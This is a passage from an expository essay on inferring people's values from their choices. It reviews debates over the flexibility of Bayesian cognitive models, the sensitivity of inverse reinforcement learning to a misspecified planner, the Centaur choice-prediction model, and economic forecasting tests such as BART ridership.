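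Suppose a participant switches from answering A to answering B at 11.5 cm. A bar of length x cm is exp(2(x − 11)) times as likely to come from category B as from category A, which is 2.72 times at 11.5 cm. A modeller can explain the late switch by assuming either that the participant believes A bars are 2.72 times as common as B bars, or that the participant minds mistaking an A for a B 2.72 times as much as mistaking a B for an A. Both explanations fit every answer equally well, but only the second is about what the participant wants.

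In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* (2012), Griffiths, Chater and colleagues reply that Bowers and Davis confuse models with frameworks. A framework is a set of tools for building models, and no experiment can refute it directly, just as none could refute the germ theory of disease as a whole. But a particular Bayesian model makes specific predictions that can fail. They add that other kinds of model have at least as much freedom. Researchers who build neural networks choose the architecture, the learning rule and the training data, whereas a Bayesian has to state the priors and utilities explicitly.

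Hahn supports this reply with examples. In one of her own studies, people judged where a body was likely to be from the testimony of unreliable witnesses. The task itself fixed the prior probabilities, so the model had no free parameters. At the other extreme is John Anderson's model of how people sort objects into categories, in which a parameter c controls how readily people start a new category. After n objects, the prior probability that the next one starts a new category is

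(1 − c) / ((1 − c) + cn).

After ten objects, this probability is 9% if c is 0.5 and 47% if c is 0.1, so the model's behaviour depends heavily on c. But each value of c gives definite predictions. Other researchers compared the model with its competitors across values of c, and some competitors did better. As Hahn points out, a flexible model can still fail, and flexibility differs from vagueness, where nobody can tell what a theory predicts.

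In their rejoinder, *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis say they never claimed that Bayesian models have more freedom than others. They argue instead that another set of priors and likelihoods would probably explain the data just as well. One of their examples is a model of reading that uses word frequency as its prior. Its creator noted that the prior could include other factors, such as the age at which people learn a word, if that were needed to fit the data. Another is a model of motion perception that matched people's judgements better after researchers added a function converting an image's actual contrast into perceived contrast.

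The two sides also disagree about how often Bayesians test their models against rivals. According to *The imaginary fundamentalists* (Chater, Goodman and colleagues, 2011), Bayesians do so rigorously. Griffiths and colleagues cite a study of visual search that compared Bayesian models with seven alternatives. Bowers and Davis argue that such comparisons are rare and that some of the rivals are too weak to test the models seriously.

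Griffiths and colleagues are right that particular Bayesian models can fail, as Anderson's did. But Bowers and Davis are also right that a successful model is weak evidence for its priors and utilities if different ones would have fit equally well. Their point matters more for inverse planning, because someone trying to infer values needs to know which utilities are correct, whereas a psychologist may be satisfied to learn that people make roughly sensible inferences.

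### Choosing the tasks and the assumptions

In *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?*, Marcus and Davis (2013) argue that researchers can also get good fits by choosing favourable tasks. In one study, Hamrick and colleagues asked people whether towers of blocks would fall. A model that combined Newtonian physics with slight errors in perceiving the blocks' positions closely matched their answers. Marcus and Davis applied the same approach to weights on a balance beam. It predicted that people would answer correctly for a wide range of arrangements, but children and many untrained adults often make mistakes, such as counting the weights and ignoring their distance from the pivot.

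This comparison counts against the claim that people apply Newtonian principles in general, though it doesn't show that the model of the towers is wrong. Marcus and Davis accept that the MIT students in the tower study might have done better on the beam too. They suspect that the published literature overrepresents the cases where such models succeed. In social reasoning, for example, they contrast a successful model of how listeners interpret words with well-known biases in how people explain one another's behaviour. The food-truck study by Baker and colleagues raises a milder version of this concern, because the researchers left out five scenes that didn't fit a rational actor.

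Their other complaint is about how researchers choose a model for each task. One example is a word game by Michael Frank and Noah Goodman. A listener sees a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, hears the word "blue", and divides $100 in bets among the objects according to which one the speaker probably means. In the published model, the speaker chooses each word with probability proportional to how specific it is. "Circle" applies to one object and "blue" to two, so a speaker who means the blue circle says "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third. This model predicted people's answers almost perfectly, but other assumptions about how people choose give very different predictions.

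| How the speaker chooses a word | How the listener bets | Bet on blue circle | Bet on blue square |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to how specific it is | In proportion to probability | $57 | $43 |
| Always the most specific word | In proportion to probability | $0 | $100 |
| In proportion to how specific it is | Everything on the likelier object | $100 | $0 |

If the value of a word is the logarithm of its specificity, the speaker's rule in the first row is softmax choice with β = 1. As β rises, the speaker approaches the rule in the second row. The objection therefore applies directly to β, the rationality coefficient in inverse planning, because changing it changes what a listener should infer about the speaker's aim.

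Frank (2014), in *Response to Marcus & Davis (2013)*, answers that nobody tuned the model to these data, since it had no fitted numerical parameters and he and his colleagues had already used the same choice rule in 2009, with an earlier model and separate data. His group and at least one other have repeated the experiment with very similar results. He thinks the remaining complaint is that the researchers tested the model on only one task. Goodman, Frank and colleagues (2015), in *Relevant and Robust*, also defend the consistency of their choice rule, and Marcus and Davis accept this point in *Still searching for principles* (2015).

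But Marcus and Davis reply that Bayesian researchers in other areas use various decision rules without a principle for choosing among them. For two very similar tasks about predicting a bouncing ball, one study assumed that people always give the most probable answer, while another used two softmax rules with four tuned parameters. In an experiment on how babies reason about squeaky toys, the model included four hypotheses, but Marcus and Davis counted 43 that seemed about equally plausible, and more than 7,500 Bayesian models that a theorist could have built from them.

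That number measures how much freedom a theorist has, but not how many of the models would have fitted the data. If nearly all of them would, we can't infer from the data which hypotheses the babies considered. If only a few would, readers need to know whether the researchers chose theirs before or after seeing the results.

Measuring the priors independently can help, and Griffiths and colleagues cite a study by Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum as an example. In one question, a friend's favourite line of poetry is line 5 of a poem, and you have to guess the poem's length. The researchers took their prior from the lengths of poems in an online collection and assumed that a favourite line was equally likely to come from anywhere in its poem.

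Marcus and Davis checked this assumption against an online set of favourite passages. Most were first or last lines, with last lines about twice as common as first ones. A model that uses this pattern predicts very different guesses. The fit also looked less impressive when they plotted how many lines people thought remained, since anyone can work out that a poem with a fifth line has at least five lines. The original researchers had measured how long poems are but only assumed how people come to quote a line. The online passages don't show what participants believed about favourite lines either. Their beliefs might have been different, and the researchers didn't ask about them.

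### How an inverse-planning model can absorb a surprise

An inverse-planning model has at least six adjustable parts: the set of possible goals and their prior probabilities, the features in the reward, the costs of actions, β, the discount factor, and the person's beliefs. The café example from the start shows the effect of adjusting each one. For a person who prefers A, walking there has a value of 1 and walking to B has a value of −1, so with β at 1 they go to B with probability 0.119. After 40 working mornings at A, the person goes to B five mornings in a row. The original model gives those five walks a probability of about 1 in 42,000.

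The modeller can rescue the model by changing any one of the six parts for that week.

| Part changed | New assumption for the week | Probability of B each morning | Conclusion about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | The person's goal is to reach B | 0.98 | Wants B this week |
| Reward features | B sells a cake worth 4 to the person | 0.88 | Still likes A's coffee but prefers the cake |
| Action costs | Each block costs 5 instead of 1 | 0.88 | Likes A but is too tired for the walk |
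| β | 0 instead of 1 | 0.50 | Likes A but chooses at random |
| Discount factor | 1/3 instead of 1 | 0.50 | Likes A but is impatient |
| Beliefs | The person thinks A is shut, and finding a locked door costs 4, as in the original example | 0.99 | Likes A as much as before |

In the last row, going to A is worth −2 − 4 = −6, because the person expects to walk two blocks and find a locked door, while going to B is still worth −1. The discount factor calculation assumes that each block takes one step and the coffee arrives one step after the last block. Lowering the discount factor can make the two walks equally attractive, but it can't make B much more likely than A, so some parts of the model can account for more unexpected behavior than others. A change of goal can explain the week at B even if its prior probability is low. That week is about 38,000 times as probable if the person now wants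 B, so a 1% prior probability of that change becomes a posterior of 99.7%.

Most of these changes work only because the modeller applies them to a single week. If walking had cost 5 a block all along, the 40 mornings at A would have been extremely unlikely. A parameter that must stay constant throughout the data is therefore much easier to test than a goal or belief that can change overnight. But temporary changes are often real. People sprain their ankles and cafés close for repairs, so a modeller who ruled out all such changes would make other mistakes.

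Researchers can also reinterpret what someone was trying to do. Marcus and Davis describe people who judge that a mixed sequence of coin flips, THTHTHHT, is more likely than eight tails in a row, although a fair coin is equally likely to produce either. Tenenbaum and Griffiths suggested that these people were in effect judging whether the coin was fair. This may be right, but Marcus and Davis argue that such explanations need independent support. Otherwise, a modeller can explain any mistake as a sensible answer to some other question.

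### Making a good fit harder to achieve

The simplest remedy is to fix parameters in advance, as Frank and his colleagues did with their choice rule. In the café case, the modeller could use the person's other trips to measure how much they dislike walking, then leave that number unchanged. She could also ask the person each morning whether they think A is open. A number fixed in advance can still be wrong, as the assumption about favourite lines of poetry shows.

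A modeller can also check what range of behaviour her model could fit before she looks at the data. In a prior predictive check, she draws parameter values at random from her priors and simulates the behaviour each set would produce. If most of the simulated people behave absurdly, she knows that something is wrong. If the simulations cover every possible outcome about equally, she knows that a good fit will mean little.

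Such a check can change how strongly the data support the flexible model of the four mornings. Suppose the modeller draws the model's three weights independently from the same bell curve, centred on zero. In 28% of draws, the simulated person goes to A on all four mornings, and in only 1.5% the person goes to A on every morning except the wet one with a friend. If every pattern has a probability of 1 in 16 when the model is false, four visits to A multiply the odds that the model is true by 4.4 and raise its probability from 50% to 82%. The earlier figure of 53% assumed that all 14 patterns were equally likely under the model.

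With the other pattern, the three weights can again fit every choice perfectly. But that pattern was less likely under the model than under chance, so the odds in favour of the model fall to 0.23 of what they were and its probability drops to 19%. A perfect fit can therefore be evidence against a model once we count all the weights the modeller might have used, not just the best ones.

This calculation already includes a penalty for complexity, because a model that spreads its probability over many outcomes can't give much to any of them. When the full calculation is difficult, researchers often use an approximation such as the Bayesian information criterion, which takes the logarithm of the likelihood at the best-fitting parameters and subtracts half the logarithm of the number of observations for each parameter. With 100 choices, the penalty is 2.3 per parameter, so adding a parameter is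 justified only if it makes the data at least ten times as probable. But the penalty is the same for every parameter, regardless of how much flexibility it adds, and it doesn't account for models that the researcher tried and abandoned.

Held-out data offer another check, but a few choices are not enough. The flexible café model can fit any three of the four choices perfectly, whatever they are. In six of the eight possible cases, the weights that fit those three allow either café on the remaining morning, so only the other two cases test the model. With hundreds of choices, a model that has only fitted chance patterns will usually predict the held-out choices badly. Held-out data are less likely to expose a systematic mistake, such as a wrong assumption about beliefs, if the same mistake fits both the fitted and the held-out data.

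Rival models should also have equal freedom to fit the data. A planning model with several tuned parameters will probably beat a habit model with none, even if the person acts from habit. In the café case, suppose a habit model has one parameter, the probability of repeating the previous day's choice. If this is 0.98 and the first morning's choice is a coin toss, the full record of 40 mornings at A and five at B is about 28,000 times as probable under the habit model as under the original planning model. Tuning β hardly helps the planning model, because β = 1 is already close to the best value for this record.

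The modeller can match the habit model's fit by giving the person a goal that has a 2% chance of changing each morning, and raising β until the person almost always walks to the preferred café. The two models then assign the same probability to the record. The goal model describes a person who wanted A for eight weeks and then wanted B, while the habit model describes someone who tends to do what they did yesterday. To choose between them, the modeller would need to test them in changed circumstances, on a morning when habit and preference lead to different cafés.

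### Predicting choices without assigning values

The habit model predicts the café choices without any claim about what the person wants. Centaur, a model that Binz and colleagues introduced in 2025, similarly predicts people's choices across a large part of experimental psychology. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model from Meta, on written records of 160 experiments, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. Given a description of an experiment and a participant's choices so far, Centaur estimates the probability of each possible next choice.

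Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose data they had held out, and it predicted choices better than specialised cognitive models in almost every experiment. It also did well when they changed the story around a familiar task, replacing spaceships with magic carpets, and in some kinds of task missing from its training data. This is strong evidence for the predictive claim, at least in psychology experiments.

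Centaur makes these predictions without anyone specifying a reward function, a discount factor or a planner. A modeller could call the logarithms of its probabilities rewards, but this would only be the log-probability reward again. The network may contain something that works like a representation of people's goals, since goals are useful for predicting choices. To find out, researchers would have to study how it produces its predictions, because their accuracy can't settle the question.

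Some critics doubt that Centaur models human thinking at all. Jeffrey Bowers, who with Davis had earlier criticised Bayesian models, worked with colleagues to test Centaur on tasks where people have obvious limits. In a short-term memory test, it could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. It could also produce reaction times of one millisecond, which no person could match. A model can therefore predict people's choices well in many experiments without sharing the limits that shape those choices.

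Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions from some of the experiments or replaced them with misleading ones. On some tasks, Centaur still predicted participants' original choices better than the specialised models did. The instructions tell participants to earn points or find the better option, so Centaur's predictions on these tasks can't depend entirely on information about the participants' goals. Regularities in earlier choices, such as a tendency to repeat an option, may be enough to predict later ones.

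Centaur can still help people who build models of goals. Binz and colleagues found choices that Centaur predicted well and a simpler model did not, then used them to improve the simpler model. A modeller could do the same with inverse planning. If her model predicts held-out choices much worse than Centaur does, it is missing some regularity in the behaviour. If it predicts them equally well with a few parameters fixed in advance, it describes the same behaviour much more briefly, but she still needs other evidence that people were pursuing the rewards in the model.

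## How far a wrong model of human error distorts inferred values

No assumed planner will match a real person exactly, so defenders and critics of inverse planning disagree partly about how close the match must be for the inferred reward to be useful. The answer depends on the kind of error and on how many rewards the modeller has already ruled out on other grounds.

### Temptation on the way to lunch

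Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe Alice, who takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café. The route passes a doughnut shop, and she eats there instead. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she could have gone to a branch closer to where she started. Evans and colleagues explain her path with hyperbolic discounting. Alice is a naive planner, so she doesn't foresee that the doughnuts will look better up close. Beth, a sophisticated planner with similar preferences, takes a longer route to the café to avoid the shop.

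Here is an invented example of how a softmax model can misread Alice. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 when she eats it and −8 a minute later, or 2 in total, and lunch at the café is worth 6. She divides the value of anything t minutes away by 1 + t. The nearer doughnut shop is four minutes away. The café is seven minutes away in another direction, and she passes a second doughnut shop two minutes before she reaches it. At the start, the nearer doughnuts are worth 10/5 − 8/6 = 0.67 to her and the café is worth 6/8 = 0.75, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the second shop, the doughnuts are worth 10 − 8/2 = 6 and the café only 6/3 = 2. With β = 1, she goes in 98.2% of the time.

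Suppose a modeller assumes softmax choice with no discounting and looks only at what Alice does at the door. The log odds of Alice choosing doughnuts are 4, so the modeller concludes that doughnuts are worth 4 more to her than the café, when they are actually worth 4 less. The model reproduces Alice's choices at the door exactly but gets her preference backwards.

Evans and colleagues built a model that infers a person's preferences, beliefs, noise and discounting together. They applied it to three lunches by one person, who chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, and this rose when they lowered the prior probability of high noise. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts and could explain the café lunch only as noise.

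The model also allows for false beliefs. Beth may have taken the long route to avoid temptation, but if a noodle shop in that direction was closed, she may have gone there for noodles, thinking it was open, and then settled for the café.

Evans and colleagues then compared the model with human judges. In one experiment, 120 people knew that the person was well informed and had already seen her choose the café twice. They rated temptation the most plausible explanation of both routes, with Alice giving in to it and Beth avoiding it. In another, people without this background explained the routes in their own words, 31 for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. They mentioned mistaken beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model also ranked temptation lower.

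Finally, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54% of them thought the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues present this as agreement with the model's 0.59, but with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, the result is also consistent with an even split. The experiments show that people consider temptation when they infer preferences, but they can't show that the café is the right answer, because the diner is invented. Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard than human judgement.

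### Long plans and missing records

A modeller can also go wrong by misjudging how far ahead someone plans. Suppose a student revises on 99 evenings and takes an exam on the hundredth day. One model assumes that she enjoys revising, and gives each evening's revision a probability of 0.999 but the exam only 0.2. Another correctly assumes that she wants to pass the exam, but describes her planning imperfectly and gives each of the 100 days a probability of 0.98. The enjoyment model gives the whole record a probability of 0.18, against 0.13 for the exam model. If the exam model's daily figure were 0.99, it would fit better, with a probability of 0.37 for the whole record. A difference of one percentage point in the daily predictions therefore changes which goal fits better. An assistant that relied on the enjoyment model would schedule more revision after the exam.

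If the data come from the student's flashcard app, they don't include the exam, so nothing in them counts against the enjoyment model. A modeller may also be wrong about which options a person had. For example, someone may buy the more expensive of two sandwiches because the cheaper one has sold out. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that mistakes about the available options can sometimes be catastrophic for the inferred reward.

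### When a wrong planner does no harm

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly when a wrong planner still leads to an acceptable inferred reward. They assume unlimited data, so the modeller knows the person's whole policy. She first decides which rewards count as equivalent, for example those that rank all policies in the same order or, less strictly, those that make the same policies optimal.

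The assumed planner, f, is robust to the person's real planner, g, if any reward that fits the behaviour under f is equivalent to the true one. This must hold whatever the true reward is. Skalse and Abate also require f to be able to produce all the behaviour that g can, and to lead to an equivalent reward when the modeller's assumption is correct. If f meets this last requirement, it is robust to a different planner g exactly when

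g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward R,

where t is some rule that replaces each reward with an equivalent one. In other words, the person must behave as the assumed planner would with an equivalent reward.

A softmax model of choice can be wrong in very few ways if the modeller needs the full ranking of policies. Two rewards that rank policies the same way produce the same softmax behaviour once their scales match, and tripling the reward has the same effect as tripling β. The modeller can therefore be wrong about β and still recover the ranking, but only if the person is a softmax chooser.

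The condition is much looser if the modeller needs only the optimal policies. It then requires only that the person has some chance of taking every action, and that the actions they take most often in each state are exactly the best ones. People who make frequent but unsystematic mistakes meet this condition. Alice doesn't, because at the shop door she usually takes the worse option. But the modeller can't check the condition from Alice's choices without already knowing which option was better for Alice.

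A wrong discount factor can violate even the looser condition. Suppose the person at the junction, who gets a reward of 1 for turning left, has a discount factor of 0.89 and the modeller assumes 0.9. One shaped reward that fits perfectly gives 90 for turning right and −10 for every step afterwards. These cancel out at 0.9, but at 0.89 the later steps subtract only 80.9, so turning right is worth 9.1 and the wrong road becomes the better choice under the inferred reward. Mistakes about where actions lead can cause similar errors through the rewards for particular outcomes.

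Much of the damage in this example comes from allowing such strange rewards. Suppose instead that the person likes being in L, and the modeller allows rewards only for being in a place. Because of the wrong discount factor, she infers a reward of 0.111 per step instead of 0.124, which is about 10% too low, but she still recommends turning left.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace the yes-or-no test with a distance between rewards. The distance runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They conclude that very mild errors in the planner can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

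A small error in the model of human choice can greatly distort the inferred reward, for example when someone chooses almost evenly between two options. If a person goes to café A 50.5% of the time, softmax choice with β = 1 makes A worth 0.02 more than B. If a slight habit lowers the figure to 49.5%, the same model makes B worth 0.02 more than A. The two inferred rewards are at the maximum distance, 1, because they rank the cafés in opposite orders. The mistake hardly matters if the person is close to indifferent, but it could matter a great deal if they care strongly and choose very noisily. The modeller can't tell which is the case from the choices alone.

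### When the damage stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe the reward by a set of parameters, θ, and assume that a modeller with the correct planner could identify θ uniquely. They measure the gap between the real and assumed planners by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is 0 when two sets of choice probabilities match and grows as they move further apart.

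Their first result is negative and concerns continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any data and any assumed planner, they can construct a person whose behaviour is as close as they like to the planner's, but whose true reward differs from the inferred one by a squared error of more than half the largest possible.

The construction changes the person's behaviour only in tiny intervals around the actions in the data. In one example, the person hugely overvalues the recorded action, but only if the true θ is close to 0. A modeller who doesn't know about this bias infers a θ close to 1. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall on exactly the actions the modeller happened to record.

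Their second result limits the error under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once an action has become less attractive as a reward parameter rises, it must not become more attractive again as the parameter rises further. Under this condition,

E[‖θ̂ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c)·E[D],

where θ̂ is the inferred reward, θ* is the true one, D is measured at the true reward, and c is a positive number that depends on how sharply the choice probabilities respond to θ. The limit applies to the squared error, so halving the gap between the planners lowers the limit on the typical error by only 29%.

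Ordinary behaviour can violate the condition. For example, Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where moving up is best when a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They also limit how much a wrong discount factor can change behaviour:

D ≤ 2|A|·R_max·|γ̂ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̂)(1 − γ*)).

|A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, and γ̂ and γ* are the assumed and true discount factors. At the junction, with a maximum reward of 1, an error of 0.01 gives a limit of 3.6, whereas replacing the person's 73–27 split with a coin toss gives a D of only 0.11. So the limit is too loose to give much reassurance about people who plan far ahead.

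The simulations were more encouraging. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, underestimated the role of chance, or were still learning a task. The error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the gap between the assumed planner and the one the simulated person actually used.

Hong and colleagues also asked ten people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players, and as they moved the assumed planner step by step from near-optimal play towards this network, the inferred reward became more accurate. This test used real human errors, but the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the pad. The improved planner was also a copy of the behaviour it was used to explain,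 and nobody has such a copy for people whose goals are unknown.

Skalse and Abate object that most real problems do not have a unique best-fitting reward. They also criticise the measure of error. A reward under which A is worth 0.01 more than B is close, on that measure, to one under which B is worth 0.01 more than A, although the two lead to opposite choices. The measure also places rewards far apart if A is worth 1 more than B under one and 1,000 more under the other, although both lead to choosing A.

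The two groups' results are compatible. If other information has already narrowed the possible rewards to one, and the person departs only slightly from the assumed planner, the error in the inferred reward can stay proportional to that departure. Without that information, even a tiny mistake about the planner can lead the model to accept rewards under which the wrong action is best.

### When a bias makes preferences easier to infer

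A bias can even help a modeller who knows about it. If Alice discounted nothing and ate at the café, the modeller would learn only that the café was worth more to her than the doughnuts' total of 2. Alice actually sets off for the café and then gives in to the doughnuts. If the modeller knows how steeply she discounts, and that she always does what looks best at the time, they can infer from her first choice that the café is worth more than 5.3 to her, and from her second that it is worth less than 18.

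Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight kinds of departure from perfect planning, including short-sightedness, optimism and softmax noise. In small random environments, they compared how much each kind of behaviour revealed about the reward to a modeller who knew which planner had produced it. With enough data, every kind except a distorted response to gains and losses had at least one setting that revealed more than perfect planning did.

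The same effect appeared in a simulated driving task with four possible rewards. The modeller knew how many steps ahead the driver planned and had to infer which reward the driver had. The table converts the average scores into a typical probability assigned to the true reward. Guessing would give 0.25.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Typical probability given to the true reward |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 |
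| 5 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 0.25 |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever the reward, so the modeller learned almost nothing about the reward. Among short-sighted drivers, those who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake, while the others merged.

The advantage depends on knowing how the person plans. When Chan and colleagues used a softmax model for people with other biases, the result could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. But in many cases, assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength worked much better than assuming softmax. Even confusing two forms of short-sightedness, planning only a limited number of steps ahead and discounting future rewards steeply, gave better results than softmax.

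These comparisons come from simulations, partly because researchers don't know real people's true rewards. Real people have several biases at once, and their biases may not have the strengths that made the simulated behaviour informative. Still, the results suggest that a modeller should worry more about missing a bias altogether than about measuring its strength exactly.

### Asking less of the planner

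Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid specifying a planner. The modeller instead assumes a limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of optimal, and keeps every reward consistent with all these limits. They prove that adding people never enlarges this set of rewards. Under certain conditions, the ideal behaviour is close to optimal under every remaining reward, even if nobody in the data comes close to behaving ideally. They also construct cases in which a maximum-entropy model with a separate β for each person keeps a substantial error, while their method's error becomes arbitrarily small.

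The method relies on the declared limits being correct. Alice loses 4 each time she chooses doughnuts at the door, an average loss of 3.9 over all her choices there. If the modeller limits the average loss to 1, the modeller keeps only rewards that make the café at most 1.02 better than doughnuts, which excludes the true reward. A limit of 4 keeps the true reward, but it also keeps rewards that make doughnuts better than the café by as much as 222. Data from other people could narrow the set of rewards, but only if those people share Alice's reward.

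*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* assumes either that a person's average shortfall compared with the best fixed strategy shrinks to zero, or that their behaviour settles into softmax choice. The paper gives guarantees for some inference methods and proves that in other cases no guarantee is possible. Its assumptions make sense for a beginner whose mistakes gradually disappear, but they do not fit Alice if she gives in to the same temptation every week.

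### Why a good fit gives little warning

A badly wrong model of planning can still fit well, as Alice's choices at the door show. Suppose the modeller uses softmax choice to compare two hypotheses, that doughnuts are 4 better and that the café is 4 better. Every doughnut lunch multiplies the odds in favour of doughnuts by about 55. After three such lunches, the odds are about 163,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer, and more data will usually make the modeller more confident in it.

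*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of misspecification. Statistical misspecification occurs when the modeller's formulas are too simple to capture the person's choice probabilities or the values of future states, and more flexible formulas can reduce it. Behavioural misspecification occurs when the person does not choose in the way the model assumes. A maximum-entropy model can still fit such behaviour perfectly, as it does with the log-probability reward, but the reward it returns may not be the person's. The paper's error limits apply only when the person chooses as the model assumes.

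The limit that Hong and colleagues prove has a related weakness. It depends on the gap between the real and assumed planners at the true reward. For Alice at the door, this gap, D, is 3.9, because a softmax chooser with her true reward would pick doughnuts 1.8% of the time, while she picks them 98.2% of the time. But the modeller can't calculate D without knowing the true reward. She can measure only the gap at the fitted reward, which is zero.

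A poor fit is more informative than a good one. In the example of the three lunches, the model without hyperbolic discounting could explain the café lunch only as noise, which made its predictions vague. Skalse and Abate cite a study by Orsini and colleagues that found detectable differences between human behaviour and data generated from the standard models. The modeller can infer from such a misfit that something is wrong, but not whether to change the planner, the beliefs or the reward.

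### Testing the conclusion with several planners

The modeller therefore needs evidence about the planner that doesn't come from the choices she is trying to explain. She could measure Alice's discounting with sums of money, since she knows the amounts. A hyperbolic discounter may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. If Alice made these choices, they would support a hyperbolic model of how she chooses lunch, but they wouldn't settle how steep the discounting should be, because she may discount doughnuts over minutes differently from money over days.

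Without such evidence, the modeller can fit several plausible planners and keep only the conclusions that hold under all of them. The table shows this for Alice's walk, assuming that she always does what looks best at the time. The number k sets how steeply she discounts, and the doughnuts are still worth 2 in total.

| Assumed planner | What setting off for the café implies about its worth | What entering the doughnut shop implies about the café's worth |
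|---|---|---|
| Naive, k = 0.5 | More than 4.7 | Less than 9.3 |
| Naive, k = 1 | More than 5.3 | Less than 18 |
| Naive, k = 2 | More than 5.8 | Less than 36.7 |
| No discounting, learns on the way that the café is shut | More than 2 | Nothing |
| No discounting, café open | More than 2 | Less than 2 |

Under the first four planners, the café is worth more than the doughnuts, but by widely different amounts. In the last row, the two choices contradict each other, so the modeller has to treat one as a slip, and her conclusion depends on which. If she had recorded only what Alice ate, she would have no evidence from the start of the walk, and the café would no longer be worth more under all of the first four planners.

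Agreement between planners is useful only if the list of planners includes the serious alternatives. The modeller should draw up the list before she sees the results and include whichever planner seems most likely to overturn her conclusion. Planners that share a mistake about the reward can also agree on a wrong answer. For example, Alice may have taken the road towards the café because it was sunny, and none of the five rows includes that possibility.

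## Whether the inferred reward predicts behaviour when circumstances change

Critics of inverse planning complain that wrong models often fit well. Defenders reply that an inferred reward is credible if it predicts what people do in new circumstances, where copying their past behaviour gives the wrong answer. Economists have run this test on real people, with some striking successes. How much we can learn about values from a success depends on which other explanations would have led to the same forecast.

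### Lucas's argument

The economist Robert Lucas made the argument famous in a 1976 paper, *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique*. Governments were using statistical models that summarised how households and firms had reacted to past policies. Lucas pointed out that these reactions depended on the policies people expected. When the policy changes, people react differently, so a model fitted under the old policy can predict badly.

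Suppose a household likes to spread its spending evenly over the next ten years and earns no interest. When the government sends a single, unexpected rebate of $1,000, the household spends $100 of it each year. A statistician who studies many such households concludes that people spend a tenth of a rebate in the year they receive it. The government then promises $1,000 every year for ten years. The statistician's rule predicts $100 of extra spending in the first year, but the household spends $1,000 because it expects another $1,000 each year. Its preference for even spending hasn't changed, so a modeller who had inferred that preference would have made the right forecast.

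Rawat and Rust cite Lucas's argument as part of the case for inferring preferences instead of only summarising choices. They add that a summary can still forecast well if past policies varied enough. For example, a government that had tried both kinds of rebate could look up what happened.

The argument also works only if the preference stays the same after the change and the modeller knows what people believe about the new policy. If the household doubts that a second cheque will arrive, it will spend $100 in the first year after all.

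### A railway nobody had ridden

The best-known test concerns BART, the San Francisco Bay Area rail system that opened in the 1970s. The economist Daniel McFadden describes the test in the transport magazine ACCESS (2002). His team surveyed commuters in 1972, surveyed a larger group in 1973, and interviewed the same people again in 1975, when BART was running.

McFadden's model was softmax choice for a single decision, so it had no discount factor. It described each way of getting to work by features such as cost and travel time, and estimated how much weight commuters gave each one. To forecast BART's share, the researchers described the new trains by the same features. A model that recorded only how often people drove or took the bus could not have forecast how many would take the train.

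| Way of getting to work | Actual share in 1975 | Forecast | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.2% | 6.3% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 12.2% | 14.9% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 21.7% | 22.9% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 59.9% | 55.8% | −4.1 |

The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of trips to work. McFadden says this forecast came from loosely applied gravity models, which predict travel between two areas from their sizes and the distance between them, and from some enthusiasm for BART.

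The model's forecast for BART was off by only 0.1 percentage points, but its forecast for the bus share was more than a fifth too high and its forecast for driving alone was 4.1 points too low. Accurate totals can also hide errors about individuals. A model that predicts too many train riders from the suburbs and too few from the city can still get the overall share right. Kenneth Train, who tested a model of this kind fitted to pre-BART data, wrote about the difficulty of getting "reasonable" forecasts from such models.

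A comment on McFadden's work, also in ACCESS, reports that BART's own planners had expected 258,500 riders in 1975, about twice the actual 131,400. The commentator knew of few later forecasts for rail systems elsewhere that came close to the actual numbers, although McFadden's models were available to anyone. Those failures count against his method only if the forecasters used it, in which case the BART result was unusually good. We can't infer from that result alone how often the method works.

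### Paying families to keep children in school

Mexico's PROGRESA programme, which the government introduced as a randomised experiment, paid families whose children attended school. Wolpin and Todd (2006), in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, fitted a model of parents' decisions about having children and sending them to school, using only data from before the programme began. They then compared the model's predictions with the effects measured in the experiment.

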